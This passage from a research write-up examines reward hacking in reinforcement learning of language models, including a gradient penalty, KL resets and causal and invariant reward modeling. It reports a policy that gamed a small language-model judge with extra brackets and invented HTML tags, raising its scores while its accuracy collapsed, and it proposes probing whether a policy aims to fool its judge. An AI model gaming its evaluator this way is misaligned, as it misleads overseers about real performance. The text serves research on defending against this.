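The clearest case of reward hacking occurred with the judge, a small language model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy's scores rose sharply while its true accuracy fell, because it had learned to raise its scores with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after it, but rose to 67.8% when it was trained with the gradient penalty.

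The fixed rules rewarded both correct answers and correct formatting. Without a penalty, the smaller policy focused too much on formatting, which is easier to learn. With the gradient penalty, it formatted its answers slightly worse but solved more problems.

On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy was 57.6% with the penalty and 54.8% without it. In the hardest categories, where the starting model was right less than 20% of the time, accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with the penalty and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without it. Ackermann and colleagues describe the neglect of hard problems as a form of reward hacking, but this result is weaker evidence than the results with the judge, because no wrong answers scored too high under the rules.

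The win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1 Nano rather than with people, because that model both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final answers. All the policies were small, and the researchers repeated the training only for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and the 0.5-billion-parameter policies on GSM8K.

### A better reward signal or a different goal?

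The gradient penalty doesn't change the reward model, so it could make the reward more accurate only by steering the policy toward answers that the reward model scores correctly.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this link in a summarization task, using a larger reward model as the ground truth. They trained the policy with a KL penalty and periodically reset the penalty's reference model to the current policy. After each reset, the weight gradient rose and then fell. As it fell, so did the sharpness of the maximum and the training reward model's errors on the policy's answers. The resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and weakening the KL penalty alone could not match this. The correlation supports their explanation, although other properties of the policy also changed during training.

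None of this shows what goal the policy has learned. A policy that tries to solve problems and one that tries to please the judge can give the same answers if the second hasn't found a way to fool the judge. To tell them apart, researchers could continue training with a new judge that has an obvious weakness, or describe such a weakness in the prompt. If the gradient penalty changed the goal, the policy should be less likely to exploit the weakness than an equally accurate policy trained without the penalty.

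### What a smoother reward would track

Researchers can also make the reward model itself invariant to irrelevant changes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that determine the true reward from those that don't, such as length and style, and argues that the reward should be insensitive to the second group. Like consistency training, this requires deciding which changes are irrelevant.

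*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) teaches this invariance with pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant qualities, such as a paraphrase and its original. It labels each pair a tie, so the reward model learns to score both answers alike. Reward models trained with such pairs were more robust than one trained only on pairs with meaningful differences. This is fairly direct evidence that training for chosen invariances can change which qualities a reward model tracks.

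Suitable pairs can be hard to make. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that it is very difficult to shorten a response from length 100 to 50 without changing anything else. It instead requires the reward to be statistically independent of length, which it describes as necessary but not sufficient for invariance. For example, a reward model could favor long answers to half of all questions and short answers to the other half. Its scores could then be independent of length overall, even though length affected every score.

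A uniform smoothness penalty might worsen a reward model's bias toward longer text. Suppose each token is a unit vector and a missing token is the zero vector. Adding 100 tokens then moves the text a Euclidean distance of 10, while changing one digit in a calculation moves it by at most 2. Because length varies on a larger scale than correctness, the linear theory predicts that a strong penalty would favor length.

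Some learned rewards are already trained with a smoothness penalty. In adversarial imitation learning, a network learns to distinguish an expert's behavior from an agent's, and its output becomes the agent's reward. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) argues that penalizing this network's input gradients keeps the agent's estimates of future reward stable. Even with stable estimates, the reward can track the wrong part of the expert's behavior.

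Distances between token vectors are a poor guide to meaning. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can change almost every word and keep the meaning. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in a language model's hidden layers instead. But if a correct proof and a flawed one are close together in those layers, a smooth reward will have to score them almost equally. Ackermann and colleagues also concede that the true reward for a mathematics problem might be zero for everything except one answer in one format, which would violate their smoothness assumption.
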